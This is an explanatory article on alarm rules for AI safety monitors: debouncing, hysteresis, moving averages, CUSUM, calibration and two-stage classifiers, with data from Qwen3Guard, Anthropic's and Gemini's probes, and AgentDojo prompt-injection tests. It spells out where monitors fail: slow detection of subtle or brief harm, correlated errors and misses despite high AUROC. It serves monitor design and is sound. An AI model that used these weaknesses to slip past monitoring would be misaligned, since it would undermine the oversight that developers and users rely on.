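Each extra reading a rule requires cuts the errors by a factor of three to four and adds more than one reading of delay. A four-reading rule can't act before the fourth harmful reading, so its shortest delay is three readings. It acts that soon about half the time. Otherwise, a low score interrupts the run and the count starts again. Adnan calls it a common misconception that a delay timer delays every alarm by the same amount.

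In their design example, Adnan and colleagues lengthen both delays from one reading to five. At every step, the error rates fall and the expected delay rises. Only this trend is usable, because the error rates are consistent with harmful scores that have a standard deviation of 2, while the expected delays are consistent with a variance of 2.

The table's delays also depend on how clearly the harm shows. Wang and Chen point out that the delay grows very quickly with *n* when readings often miss the harm. If the harmful scores average 1 instead of 2, so that only half of them reach the threshold, a single-reading rule has a mean delay of 1 reading. Requiring two, three or four readings raises that to 5, 13 or 29. A rule tuned on blatant examples may therefore be very slow on subtle ones.

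A four-reading rule can also miss brief harm. An episode that lasts three readings can't trigger it unless a stray high score came just before. An episode of four readings triggers it about half the time, whereas the single threshold catches 84% of episodes that last only one reading.

The delay before turning off matters too. If the gate turns on after *n* high scores in a row but turns off at the first low one, it is on only when the last *n* scores were all high. With *n* = 4, the false-alarm rate falls below 0.1%, but the missed-alarm rate rises to 50% because single low scores keep turning the gate off while the harm is still happening.

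### What each rule buys for its delay

This table compares the delay and error rates of each rule, using the same safe and harmful scores. Every rule is symmetrical, so its false-alarm and missed-alarm rates are equal. The moving averages use a single threshold of 1.

| Rule | Each error rate | Mean delay, in readings |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 1 | 15.9% | 0.2 |
| Raise at 2, clear at 0 | 4.4% | 1.0 |
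| Average of three scores | 4.2% | 1.1 |
| On-delay and off-delay of two | 5.3% | 1.6 |
| Average of five scores | 1.3% | 2.0 |
| On-delay and off-delay of three | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| Raise at 3, clear at −1 | 0.84% | 5.3 |
| On-delay and off-delay of four | 0.33% | 5.3 |

At a delay of about one reading, separating the thresholds works as well as averaging and better than waiting for two readings. At a delay of about five readings, it works less well than counting because few harmful scores reach 3. Averaging does better than counting at similar error rates because it takes into account how high each score is.

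A reading may cover one token, a sentence or a whole agent action, so a delay of five readings can mean a fraction of a second or five executed commands. The tolerable delay depends on what the system can do before the monitor acts.

### Adding up the evidence

A counter also forgets everything at the first low score. The statistical method CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", keeps a running total instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting factory output. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, define it as follows. Let *f*₁(*x*) be the probability density of a score *x* under harmful behavior, and *f*₀(*x*) its density under safe behavior. At each reading,

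new total = max(0, old total + log(*f*₁(*x*) / *f*₀(*x*))),

and the monitor triggers when the total reaches a limit *b*. Scores that are likelier under harmful behavior push the total up, and the others push it down. Because the total can't go below zero, a long safe period doesn't build up credit that later harm would have to use up.

In the running example, the logarithm is 2*x* − 2, so a score of 1 adds nothing, a score of 2 adds 2 and a score of 0 subtracts 2. Suppose the limit is 4.1 and the scores are 0.5, 1.8, 0.9 and 2.4. The totals after each reading are 0, 1.6, 1.4 and 4.2, so the monitor triggers at the fourth reading. A three-reading on-delay with its threshold at 1 would restart its count at 0.9 and still need two more scores above 1 after the fourth reading.

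For a monitor that stops the system permanently, the natural measure of false alarms is the average number of safe readings before a false trigger. The next table compares on-delays of two, three and four readings with two other rules tuned to match each on-delay's average. The CUSUM figures are approximate.

| Mean safe readings before a false trigger | 46 | 296 | 1,875 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay with an on-delay of two, three or four | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
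| Delay with a higher single threshold | 1.0 | 3.2 | 8.8 |
| Delay with CUSUM | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

A single threshold of about 2.0 outperforms the two-reading on-delay, and one of about 2.7 matches the three-reading one. Waiting is worthwhile only when false triggers must be very rare. CUSUM is the fastest throughout, though its advantage over the higher threshold is small in the first column.

CUSUM's lead reflects a general theorem. In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst-case average delay, which assumes that the change happens at the worst possible moment and follows the least helpful readings. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts his proof that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the best achievable delay when false alarms are very rare. Later proofs, which Xie and colleagues summarize, showed that a slightly modified CUSUM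 is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that this means no rule that goes at least as long between false alarms on average has a shorter worst-case average delay.

When false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is roughly log(*T*) / *D*, where *T* is the average number of safe readings between false alarms and *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average amount that a harmful reading adds to the total. Here *D* is 2, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 1.15 readings to the delay. If the monitor separated safe from harmful scores less well and *D* fell to 1, the delay would roughly double.

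CUSUM is most useful when each reading carries little information. Xie and colleagues simulate readings with a standard deviation of 1, whose average rises from 0 to 0.1 at the 500th reading. The change is invisible in a plot of the raw readings, but CUSUM detects it 60 readings later. Halving the limit to speed up detection causes a false alarm at reading 112 in the same run.

The theorem assumes that the readings are independent, that the developer knows both distributions, and that the change is sudden and lasting. An AI monitor may face many kinds of harm, each with its own distribution of scores. Xie and colleagues describe versions that try every candidate distribution and keep the best fit, or take a weighted average over all of them. These generally can't update a single running total, so they need more memory and computation.

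Which rule is optimal also depends on the goal. If the goal is to maximize the chance of catching a change at the reading where it happens, subject to a limit on false alarms, the best rule is what Xie and colleagues call a Shewhart chart, which compares the latest likelihood ratio with a single threshold. In the running example, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so comparing the score itself with a threshold is equivalent. This goal suits an agent that could delete a database with one command, because later readings would come too late to prevent the damage.

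CUSUM determines only when the gate starts acting. In the example, the total climbs to about 40 during 20 harmful readings, and it would then take around 18 safe readings to fall back to the limit of 4.1. A reversible gate needs either a cap on the total or a separate CUSUM to detect the return to safe behavior.

### When errors last

Every figure so far assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't when a monitor scores a growing reply. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) tested a monitor that scores each token for hallucination, meaning content that is false or unsupported by the source material. On text without hallucinations, neighboring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and about 22 of them together carried as much information as one independent score.

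If the safe scores in the running example had this correlation, a score above 1 would be followed by another 79% of the time, up from 16%. Two high scores in a row would occur at 12.5% of readings, compared with 2.5% if scores were independent. Averaging three scores would reduce their standard deviation by about 3% instead of 42%. In the extreme case where the error never changes, a four-reading on-delay would still add a delay of at least three readings and would prevent no errors.

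When the true score is on the threshold, a single threshold activates 25 times per 100 readings if the errors are independent, but only about 5.5 times if consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.94. So when errors persist from one reading to the next, the extra rules have less chatter to remove and are worse at removing mistakes. Spacing the readings out makes their errors somewhat more independent, but requiring two scores 22 tokens apart adds a delay of at least 22 tokens.

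A developer who sets a threshold as if the scores were independent can end up with a false-alarm rate above or below the intended one. An on-delay will trigger falsely more often than planned, as the 12.5% figure suggests. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) describes the opposite problem in detectors that compare overlapping windows of data. Their false alarms come in clusters, so the average wait for the first one is longer than intended. The paper reports that such detectors are often too insensitive to catch real changes, without their users knowing. Longer windows overlap more, which makes the problem worse.

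Formulas for the delay are also inaccurate when scores are correlated. For Itkin's monitor with CUSUM, the formula for independent scores gives a delay of 5.9 tokens when false alarms are 100 tokens apart on average. The measured delay was 11.5 tokens, counting only the quarter of hallucinations that the monitor caught. The standard correction for correlated data gives about 126 tokens. This is too high because the correction applies over periods much longer than the 22-token correlation time, and the monitor usually reacted within 22 tokens.

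One remedy is to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate returns to its target. In the simulations in *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013), this significantly lengthened the delay when the correlation was positive. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) finds higher thresholds workable when correlation is mild. When it is strong, the paper recommends predicting each score from the previous ones and looking for changes in the prediction errors, which are closer to independent.

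That approach detects sudden changes more easily than gradual ones. With a correlation of 0.94, if the score jumps by two of its standard deviations, the first prediction error is nearly six times the standard deviation of the usual prediction errors, which is easy to spot. Later errors average only about a third of that standard deviation because the prediction has adapted to the new level. A harmful trend that builds gradually never produces the large first error.

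An AI gate that swaps models can also add to the correlation, because swapping creates feedback. *Design and Assessment of Delay Timer Alarm Systems for Nonlinear Chemical Processes* (Tulsyan, Alrowaie and Gopaluni, 2017) notes that feedback creates strong correlations even in a process that had none, and that the usual definitions of false-alarm and missed-alarm rates then no longer apply. A developer can measure error rates and delays by replaying recorded sessions in their original order, but recordings made without the gate won't include its effect on the scores.

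## What do safety classifiers for language models use?

Published safety classifiers mostly use on-delays, counts and averages, which guard against false triggering. They seldom have a threshold for clearing an alarm, because systems usually respond to a high score by refusing the request or ending the reply, and neither action requires a later return to normal. Four designs that show the range are Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team, the Streaming Content Monitor from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ and Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini.

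### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

A classifier can check a reply after every token, after every sentence, or once at the end. According to *SentGuard* (2026), checking every token gives the shortest delay, but it takes one classifier call per token, and the classifier is often judging an unfinished thought. Checking the finished reply gives the classifier the full context, but too late to intervene while the model is writing. *SentGuard* checks each sentence while the model writes the next one, and the user sees only sentences that have passed.

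If a service displays each token immediately, a gate that needs five more tokens exposes the user to five more tokens of harmful text. Holding text back like this until the check finishes avoids that exposure but slows the reply.

The simplest gate for token scores ends the reply at the first token flagged as unsafe. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that such guards often refuse harmless content on sensitive subjects, because they judge each token without the text that follows. Each token is also another chance for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless token in 1,000 and its errors were independent, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token replies. This figure would be lower if errors persisted across neighboring tokens, but it would still rise with reply length.

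### Two unsafe tokens in a row

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe two versions of their classifier. One reads finished replies. The other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, labels each new token safe, controversial or unsafe in light of the text so far. The controversial label is for content that some platforms would allow and others wouldn't, and the operator decides which way to count it. The gate works like this:

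1. Label the newest token.
2. If that token and the one before it are both unsafe or controversial, flag the reply from that point.
3. Otherwise, go on to the next token.

This is an on-delay of two readings, with one token per reading, and Zhao and colleagues themselves call it debouncing.

To measure the delay, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in each reply, because they seldom agreed on an exact token. In 813 replies without visible reasoning, the first token the classifier flagged fell inside the marked sentence about 86.0% of the time. Another 569 samples began with the model's reasoning, which tends to be informal and loosely structured, followed by its answer. The classifier detected the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of these.

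The 86.0% is less impressive than it sounds because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of these replies, as Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React*. A classifier that triggered almost at once would therefore do well. The test also can't measure false alarms, because all 813 replies are unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues ran the released models on the same replies and counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. With controversial content counted as unsafe, the largest model flagged 89.9% of the replies on time, 2.2% late and 7.9% not at all. Most of its failures were therefore misses, which a faster gate would not necessarily fix. It also flagged 4.6% of a set of harmless replies written to resemble unsafe ones.

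Neither paper tests the two-token rule on its own. Zhao and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time, on the controversial label and on a step that cleans up the training labels, both for the version that reads finished replies. Kavumba and colleagues use the rule in their own classifier and vary only how they build its training data. Neither paper compares the rule with a one-token or three-token version, so the results can't be attributed to it.

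Requiring a second unsafe token may have only a small effect. Qwen3Guard's training data labels the first unsafe token and every token after it as unsafe, so a correct detection should usually last into the next token and be delayed by only one token. If false alarms also persist across neighboring tokens, as errors did in Itkin's hallucination monitor, the requirement will remove few of them.

*TrajGuard* (2026) tests waiting more directly. It tracks a language model's internal states and calls a second classifier when a warning persists. Calling the classifier after a single step added 8.9 percentage points to the false-positive rate. Waiting for five steps added 0.8 points but delayed the intervention, and the developers chose three. Waiting helped even though TrajGuard already smooths its signal over eight steps. A higher threshold might have removed some of the same false alarms.

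Qwen3Guard can also trigger a retry instead of ending the reply. Zhao and colleagues connected it to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, withdraws a flagged passage and has the model try again, up to five times. On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of replies that a larger Qwen model judged safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with reasoning turned off. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 with reasoning turned on. CARE can return to normal after a flag, and the cap on retries stops it from cycling forever.

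### Counting harmful tokens

The Streaming Content Monitor uses a rule that Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call delay-*k*:

1. Compare each new token's score with a threshold.
2. If the score reaches the threshold, add one to a count.
3. When the count reaches *k*, end the reply.

A safe token leaves the count unchanged, whereas in an on-delay it would reset the count to zero. If *k* = 3 and the monitor labels six tokens harmful, safe, harmful, safe, safe, harmful, the reply ends at the sixth token. Neither a rule that required three harmful tokens in a row nor Qwen3Guard's two-token rule would have triggered.

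The training labels help explain this choice. Within each harmful sentence, Li and colleagues labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not function words such as "the" and "of". A monitor that learns these labels well will not flag the function words, which interrupt runs of harmful tokens, so a rule that required a long run could miss obviously harmful text.

Li and colleagues report results for each value of *k*, giving the clearest published picture of how waiting affects a classifier of finished or unfinished replies. At *k* = 1, about 84% of the replies the monitor stopped were harmful (its precision), and it stopped about 99% of all harmful replies (its recall). As *k* increased toward ten, precision rose to about 98% and recall fell to about 91%. With 44% of the replies in their data harmful, this means the monitor wrongly stopped roughly 15% of harmless replies at *k*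 = 1 and 1.5% as *k* neared ten, while the share of harmful replies it missed rose from 1% to 9%.

Precision would be far lower in ordinary use, where harmful replies are rarer. If one reply in 1,000 were harmful, a monitor with the second pair of error rates would stop about 16 harmless replies for every harmful one.

Because the count never goes down, long replies are more likely to trigger the monitor by accident. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 200, with independent errors, and *k* is 5. It would stop about one in 6,000 harmless replies of 100 tokens, but more than half of those of 1,000 tokens. Counting only the most recent few hundred tokens would prevent this. A service that produces long documents should use documents of similar length to choose *k*.

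On average, the monitor needed only the first 18% of a reply's tokens, and it caught about half of the harmful replies within the first 10%. These percentages are measured from the start of the reply, not the start of the harm, so they partly reflect how early the harm appeared.

### Training on unfinished text

Some false triggers come from a classifier's training, and better training can remove them without adding delay. Li and colleagues tested this by training an ordinary classifier on complete replies and using it on partial ones. The 7-billion-parameter version wrongly stopped 37% of harmless replies. A Streaming Content Monitor of the same size, trained on token labels, wrongly stopped about 2%. Each used the value of *k* that worked best for it.

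In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect without debouncing. Their test counts a reply as unsafe if any token's score passes 0.5. When they labeled every token of a harmful reply as harmful during training, the classifier stopped 137 harmless test replies and missed 10 harmful ones. They then let the labels shift over several rounds of training toward the point where the classifier's own score had risen. This version stopped 38 harmless replies and missed 31 harmful ones. A higher threshold might have produced part of the same trade-off.

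With the revised labels, flagging a reply when any token crossed the threshold was almost as accurate as judging it by the last token alone. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 93.57 and 93.67 out of 100, so acting on a single crossing caused few extra errors. However, ADTGuard carries an estimate of risk from each token to the next, which probably smooths its scores. Wei and colleagues also penalized the classifier during training whenever its score fell, but this barely changed the any-token F1 score.

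### Averaging over sixteen tokens

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe, which multiplies the model's internal activations by learned weights and adds up the results. The model has already computed the activations, so running the probe on every token takes almost no extra compute. The probe's score is a logit, which is positive when the estimated probability of harm is above 50% and negative when it is below.

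Cunningham and colleagues average the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training. Suppose harmless text scores −4 and the threshold is 0. One stray token would need a score of +60 to raise the average to 0. If the text turns harmful and every token then scores +3, the average passes 0 on the tenth harmful token.

After training, the probe switches to an exponential average because this requires storing only one number. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the exponential average because the 16-token window already worked well.

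Their second change is to give some tokens more weight than others in training. A harmful reply and a harmless one may open with the same innocent sentence, but the label describes the whole exchange, so ordinary training would pull the probe toward a score of 50% on that sentence. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each token a weight that grows exponentially with its averaged logit. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless then hardly count, even in a harmful exchange, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

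They tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get weapons information. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe trained without either change let through the largest share of harmful replies. Either change alone lowered that share, and the two together lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. The evaluation scores came from the exponential average, so this ablation shows the value of averaging during training but not how much averaging during use contributes.

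### The highest ten-token average

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their probes read the prompt and not the reply, so a longer averaging window doesn't expose anyone to more harmful text. The design they selected works in three steps:

1. For every run of ten consecutive tokens, take a weighted average of the token scores, using weights that the probe has learned.
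2. Keep the highest of these averages.
3. Compare it with the threshold.

The highest average so far never falls as the probe moves through the prompt, so one bad passage is enough to flag the prompt, however much harmless text follows.

This matters for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on prompts that included entire code repositories. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

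| Method | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Misses on long harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole prompt | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over the whole prompt | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, highest exponential average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax probe, highest single-token scores | 7.8% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 1.2% | 3.0% |
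| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Averaging the scores over the whole prompt nearly always missed the harmful request because the surrounding code diluted it. Using the highest single scores fixed that, but in a prompt this long a few harmless tokens are likely to score high by chance. The ten-token average kept both missed requests and false alarms low.

The probes in the table differ in more than their averaging. In a narrower comparison, Kramár and colleagues tested the selected type of probe using its highest single-token scores instead of the ten-token averages. False alarms on long prompts rose from 1.2% to 1.9%, and misses fell from 3.0% to 1.7%. In a larger version of the probe, the same change raised false alarms from 1.0% to 6.5% and cut misses from 5.2% to zero. Averaging reduced false alarms and increased misses in both cases, but by very different amounts.

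Training on long prompts was another solution. An attention probe trained that way had 1.2% false alarms and 1.3% misses, but the training cost 22 times as much.

### Sending uncertain cases to a second classifier

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both follow the low-compute probe with a slower, more accurate classifier. In Anthropic's system, the probe can't trigger a refusal by itself. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the final score is a weighted average of the probe's logit (55%) and the classifier's (45%). The first-stage threshold can be low because a false alarm there only uses some extra compute.

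From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested this system in a shadow deployment, where it scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of that traffic to the second classifier, and the complete system would have refused 0.05% of queries. Fewer than one in 100 escalated cases would therefore have ended in a refusal.

| Anthropic system | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Share of real queries refused |
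|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original Constitutional Classifiers. Two of the intermediate systems refused a smaller share of queries than the final one. The final system's main advantage over them is that it uses less compute, though testers also found fewer serious gaps in it. Since it refused only 0.05% of queries, it can't have wrongly refused more than that. The refusal rate doesn't show how many harmful queries got through.

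The Gemini design has two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if its score is below the lower threshold and treats it as harmful if its score is above the upper one. Scores in between fall in the review band, and those prompts go to a larger Gemini model for a decision. Unlike Anthropic's first stage, this probe can either pass a prompt or classify it as harmful without a second model, so the larger model handles only the uncertain cases.

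In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss in this error rate. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination of the two can outperform Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. If all prompts cost the same to check, sending 8% of them would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending all of them, so the two figures may describe different settings, or the prompts sent to Flash may be shorter than average.

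Widening the band sends more prompts to the larger model. Beyond a certain point, this raised the error rate, because the larger model began to override the probe's correct classifications.

### Why a review band is not hysteresis

A review band and a gate with hysteresis both have two thresholds, and a diagram of one can look just like a diagram of the other. The difference is that the band has no memory. Take a gate with a raise threshold of 0.80 and a clear threshold of 0.70, and a review band that covers the scores between the same two numbers:

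| Score | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate with hysteresis | off | on | on | off | off |
| Review band | review | block | review | pass | review |

The score of 0.76 appears twice. The gate is on the first time and off the second because it keeps its previous state. The band sends both readings to review, regardless of earlier scores.

A band therefore doesn't prevent chattering, and it adds a second boundary that noise can push a score across. A score that hovers around 0.70 alternates between passing and going to review, and one that hovers around 0.80 alternates between review and a block. The user may not notice if the reviewer passes the first and blocks the second, because the outcome is then the same on both sides of each boundary. But a language model acting as the reviewer can give different verdicts on identical text, as Ayyagari's judges did,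 so even a steady score of 0.76 could lead to a block at one reading and a pass at the next.

The lack of memory hardly matters for a monitor that scores each prompt once, as the Gemini probes do, because a single decision can't switch back and forth. It matters when a service scores the same conversation repeatedly. Such a service can add memory by keeping the reviewer's verdict until the score leaves the band by a set margin. It could also apply an off-delay to the review by leaving the conversation with the stronger classifier until the scores have stayed low for several readings.

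## Does smoothing beat a well-chosen single threshold?

Developers who average or count scores rarely report how a single threshold would have performed at the same false-alarm rate. In the closest comparison, Schirmer and colleagues tested their stopping rule against a statistical test that uses every score so far. The stopping rule did about as well on two of three datasets and raised alarms earlier on all three. Much of its success comes from how they chose the threshold.

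### One threshold for a whole output

Schirmer and colleagues used conformal risk control, a method for keeping an average error rate below a chosen limit. Their scores measure safety, so a low score triggers the alarm. To limit false alarms:

1. Collect *n* safe outputs like the ones the monitor will see, and score each of them at every step.
2. For each possible threshold, count the outputs whose score falls below it at any step. Call this count *k*.
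3. Choose the highest threshold for which (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no more than the limit.

With 199 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, at most nine may trigger the alarm. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next output as a false alarm in advance. With fewer than 19 safe outputs, even a threshold that none of them crosses can't meet a 5% limit.

The method counts each output once, however many of its scores are low, so successive scores don't have to be independent. However, it assumes that later outputs resemble the calibration ones. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold with too many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter version, which stays within the limit with a chosen level of confidence but usually catches less.

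### A test that uses every score

The rival method comes from Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, who designed it to stop AI agents that are going to fail at their task. After each step, it calculates the ratio

*M* = (probability of the scores so far if the run will fail) / (probability of the same scores if it will succeed).

If the developer knew both probabilities exactly, stopping a run when *M* reaches 20 would stop at most 5% of successful runs, however long they lasted. For a limit of *α* instead of 5%, the stopping point is 1/*α*.

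In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues fit a separate logistic regression that predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If half the calibration runs succeeded and the current run has a predicted 20% chance of success, *M* is 0.8/0.2, or 4. *M* reaches 20 when the predicted chance falls to about 4.8%.

Logistic regression adds up the scores with learned weights, so it is a kind of smoothing. Like CUSUM, it accumulates evidence over time. But the 1/*α* guarantee no longer holds exactly when the ratio is estimated, so a calibrated version records the highest *M* from each successful calibration run and sets the stopping point from those values.

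### Which method did better?

Schirmer and colleagues gave both methods the same scores and calibration data. In MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the monitor is meant to flag wrong solutions as a model writes them. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and a small Mistral model solved 26%. FineHarm contains single replies, which the Streaming Content Monitor scored token by token. Anthropic Red Teaming contains conversations in which testers tried to get harmful replies, and the moderation model Llama Guard scored each conversation after every turn.

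False alarms stayed within the limit except with the sequential test that used the 1/*α* stopping point, which exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on the Mistral solutions. That version also caught the most wrong solutions at low limits, so part of its lead came from extra false alarms. The calibrated sequential test caught about as many wrong solutions as the stricter single threshold.

On FineHarm, the single thresholds caught almost all the harmful replies, more than the other methods did. On Red Teaming, the calibrated sequential test caught the most, although no method caught more than 80%. The single thresholds acted earlier on all three datasets, and on MATH they flagged wrong solutions about halfway through.

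The delay figures may be biased in favor of the single thresholds. Schirmer and colleagues average the delay over only the outputs that each method caught. A method that also catches some difficult cases near the end will have a longer average delay, even if it is as fast on the rest. Schirmer and colleagues also measure delay from the start of the output, not from the first error or harmful sentence.

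The study did not test hysteresis, consecutive-reading rules or a simple moving average, so its results don't rule out a benefit from an on-delay such as Qwen3Guard's two-token rule. They also don't show when an intervention should end, because every monitor in the study stops for good.

Sadhuka and colleagues found a clear advantage for the sequential test. It caught 78% of failing runs on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a false-alarm limit of 40%, while a calibrated single threshold on the same scores caught 36%. On MATH, with a limit of 30%, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, compared with at least 6.8 for every alternative.

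The HotpotQA gap exists partly because the single threshold used less of its false-alarm allowance. It stopped only 12% of successful runs, against 31% for the sequential test, although both were allowed to stop up to 40%. The scores came from a language model that wrote its estimates of success as text, and such estimates often take only a few round values. If many successful runs share the same lowest score, moving the threshold past that value turns all of them into false alarms. A ratio built from several scores takes more distinct values, which makes it easier to set a threshold close to the 40% limit.

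Coarse scores can prevent a monitor from raising any alerts. *PrefixGuard* (2026) sorts an agent's progress into a few risk states. With a false-alarm limit of 10%, it raised no alerts in 25 of its 48 test runs. Successful tasks reached the highest-risk state so often that alerting on it would have exceeded the limit.

The two studies probably disagree largely because their scores differed in quality. The monitor used on FineHarm was trained on that dataset's token labels, so a single score indicating harm was strong evidence, and waiting for more scores added little. Llama Guard had no such training on Red Teaming, and the test that combined scores caught more there, as the earlier CUSUM results would suggest.

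### How false alarms add up

Both methods set their limit for a whole output or run. A developer who sets it for each check gets many more false alarms than intended. If a safe task goes through *n* independent checks and each has a false-alarm rate *p*, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the figures for a rate of 5%:

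| Independent checks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

When the checks are not independent, the chance can be anywhere from *p* to *np*, which is 5% to 50% for ten checks at 5% each. The rate per check doesn't determine the rate per task, so the developer has to measure the rate per task directly.

Keeping the chance of any false alarm at 5% over 20 independent checks requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.26% per check. In the running example, where safe scores average 0 and harmful ones 2, this raises the threshold from 1.64 to 2.80. The share of harmful readings that reach it falls from 64% to 21%, and the mean delay rises from 0.6 readings to 3.7.

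The best argument for combining scores is that a long task requires a single threshold so high that only an extreme reading can reach it, yet several fairly high readings in a row may be just as strong a sign of harm.

### When a good ranking gives a poor alarm

Researchers often summarize a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC doesn't involve a threshold. Gao tested whether monitors with a high AUROC also work as alarms.

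The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the results an agent gets from its tools. Gao's monitors examined the agent, a small Qwen model, just after it received such a result, to predict whether it would carry out the planted instruction. Gao ran each case up to ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if any safe run triggered the monitor, and as a detection if any unsafe run did.

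One probe, which averaged the model's internal activity over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. At the setting meant for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, and at the 10% setting it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so both thresholds were too strict for the test cases.

Three other monitors had the opposite problem, producing 18.7% to 20.0% false alarms with thresholds meant to give 10%. For the monitor with the 18.7% rate, Gao calculates that a result this high would occur about once in 570 tries if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The cases had probably changed in some way that affected the scores.

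A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss every unsafe case. Suppose 6% of safe cases score higher than every unsafe case, and every unsafe case scores higher than the other 94%. The AUROC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags at most 5% of safe cases must be above every unsafe score, so it detects none of the unsafe cases.

The test had 38 unsafe cases, fewer than the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance, so Gao labels the result as having insufficient support. Catching none of the 38 is also consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The result doesn't mean that probes always fail as alarms. On two other datasets, monitors that combined a probe with other evidence caught 64% and 72% of the target cases at the 5% setting, with fewer false alarms than the limit allowed.

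AUROC also doesn't measure when an alarm comes. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, built monitors for replies that get stuck repeating themselves. On one model, a probe and a rule that used only the reply's length both had an AUROC of about 0.999. The probe's first alarm typically came 172 tokens before the repetition began, while the length rule's came more than 3,000 tokens after the repetition began, when the reply had already used up its token limit.

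### Calibrating the complete rule

A threshold that suits raw scores won't suit smoothed ones. Suppose a safe reply has risk scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.90 and 0.40, with high scores triggering the alarm. Each rule compares something different with its threshold:

| Rule | Value compared with the threshold | Highest value in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Latest score | 0.90 |
| Moving average of three | Mean of the last three scores | 0.53 |
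| On-delay, two readings | Lower of the last two scores | 0.40 |

An on-delay of two compares the lower of the last two scores with the threshold, because both have to reach it. To calibrate any of these rules, the developer records the highest value the rule produces in each of many safe replies, then sets the threshold so that only the permitted number exceed it. Sadhuka and colleagues prove that their version of this procedure works for any fixed formula that uses the scores so far.

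If the developer sets the threshold on raw scores and adds smoothing afterwards, the monitor will raise fewer false alarms than the limit allows. It will also miss more harm and act later than necessary, because averages of harmful scores reach extreme values less often. Recalibrating on the smoothed scores lowers the threshold and recovers some of the lost detection, so a comparison that skips this step understates how well smoothing performs.

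When a rule has several parts, the easiest approach is to replay recorded traffic through all of them together. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) does this for a system that watches a safety classifier's traffic. It samples 400 draws, each of which replays ten whole streams, and accepts a set of thresholds only if at least 70% of the draws have no false alarms in any stream.

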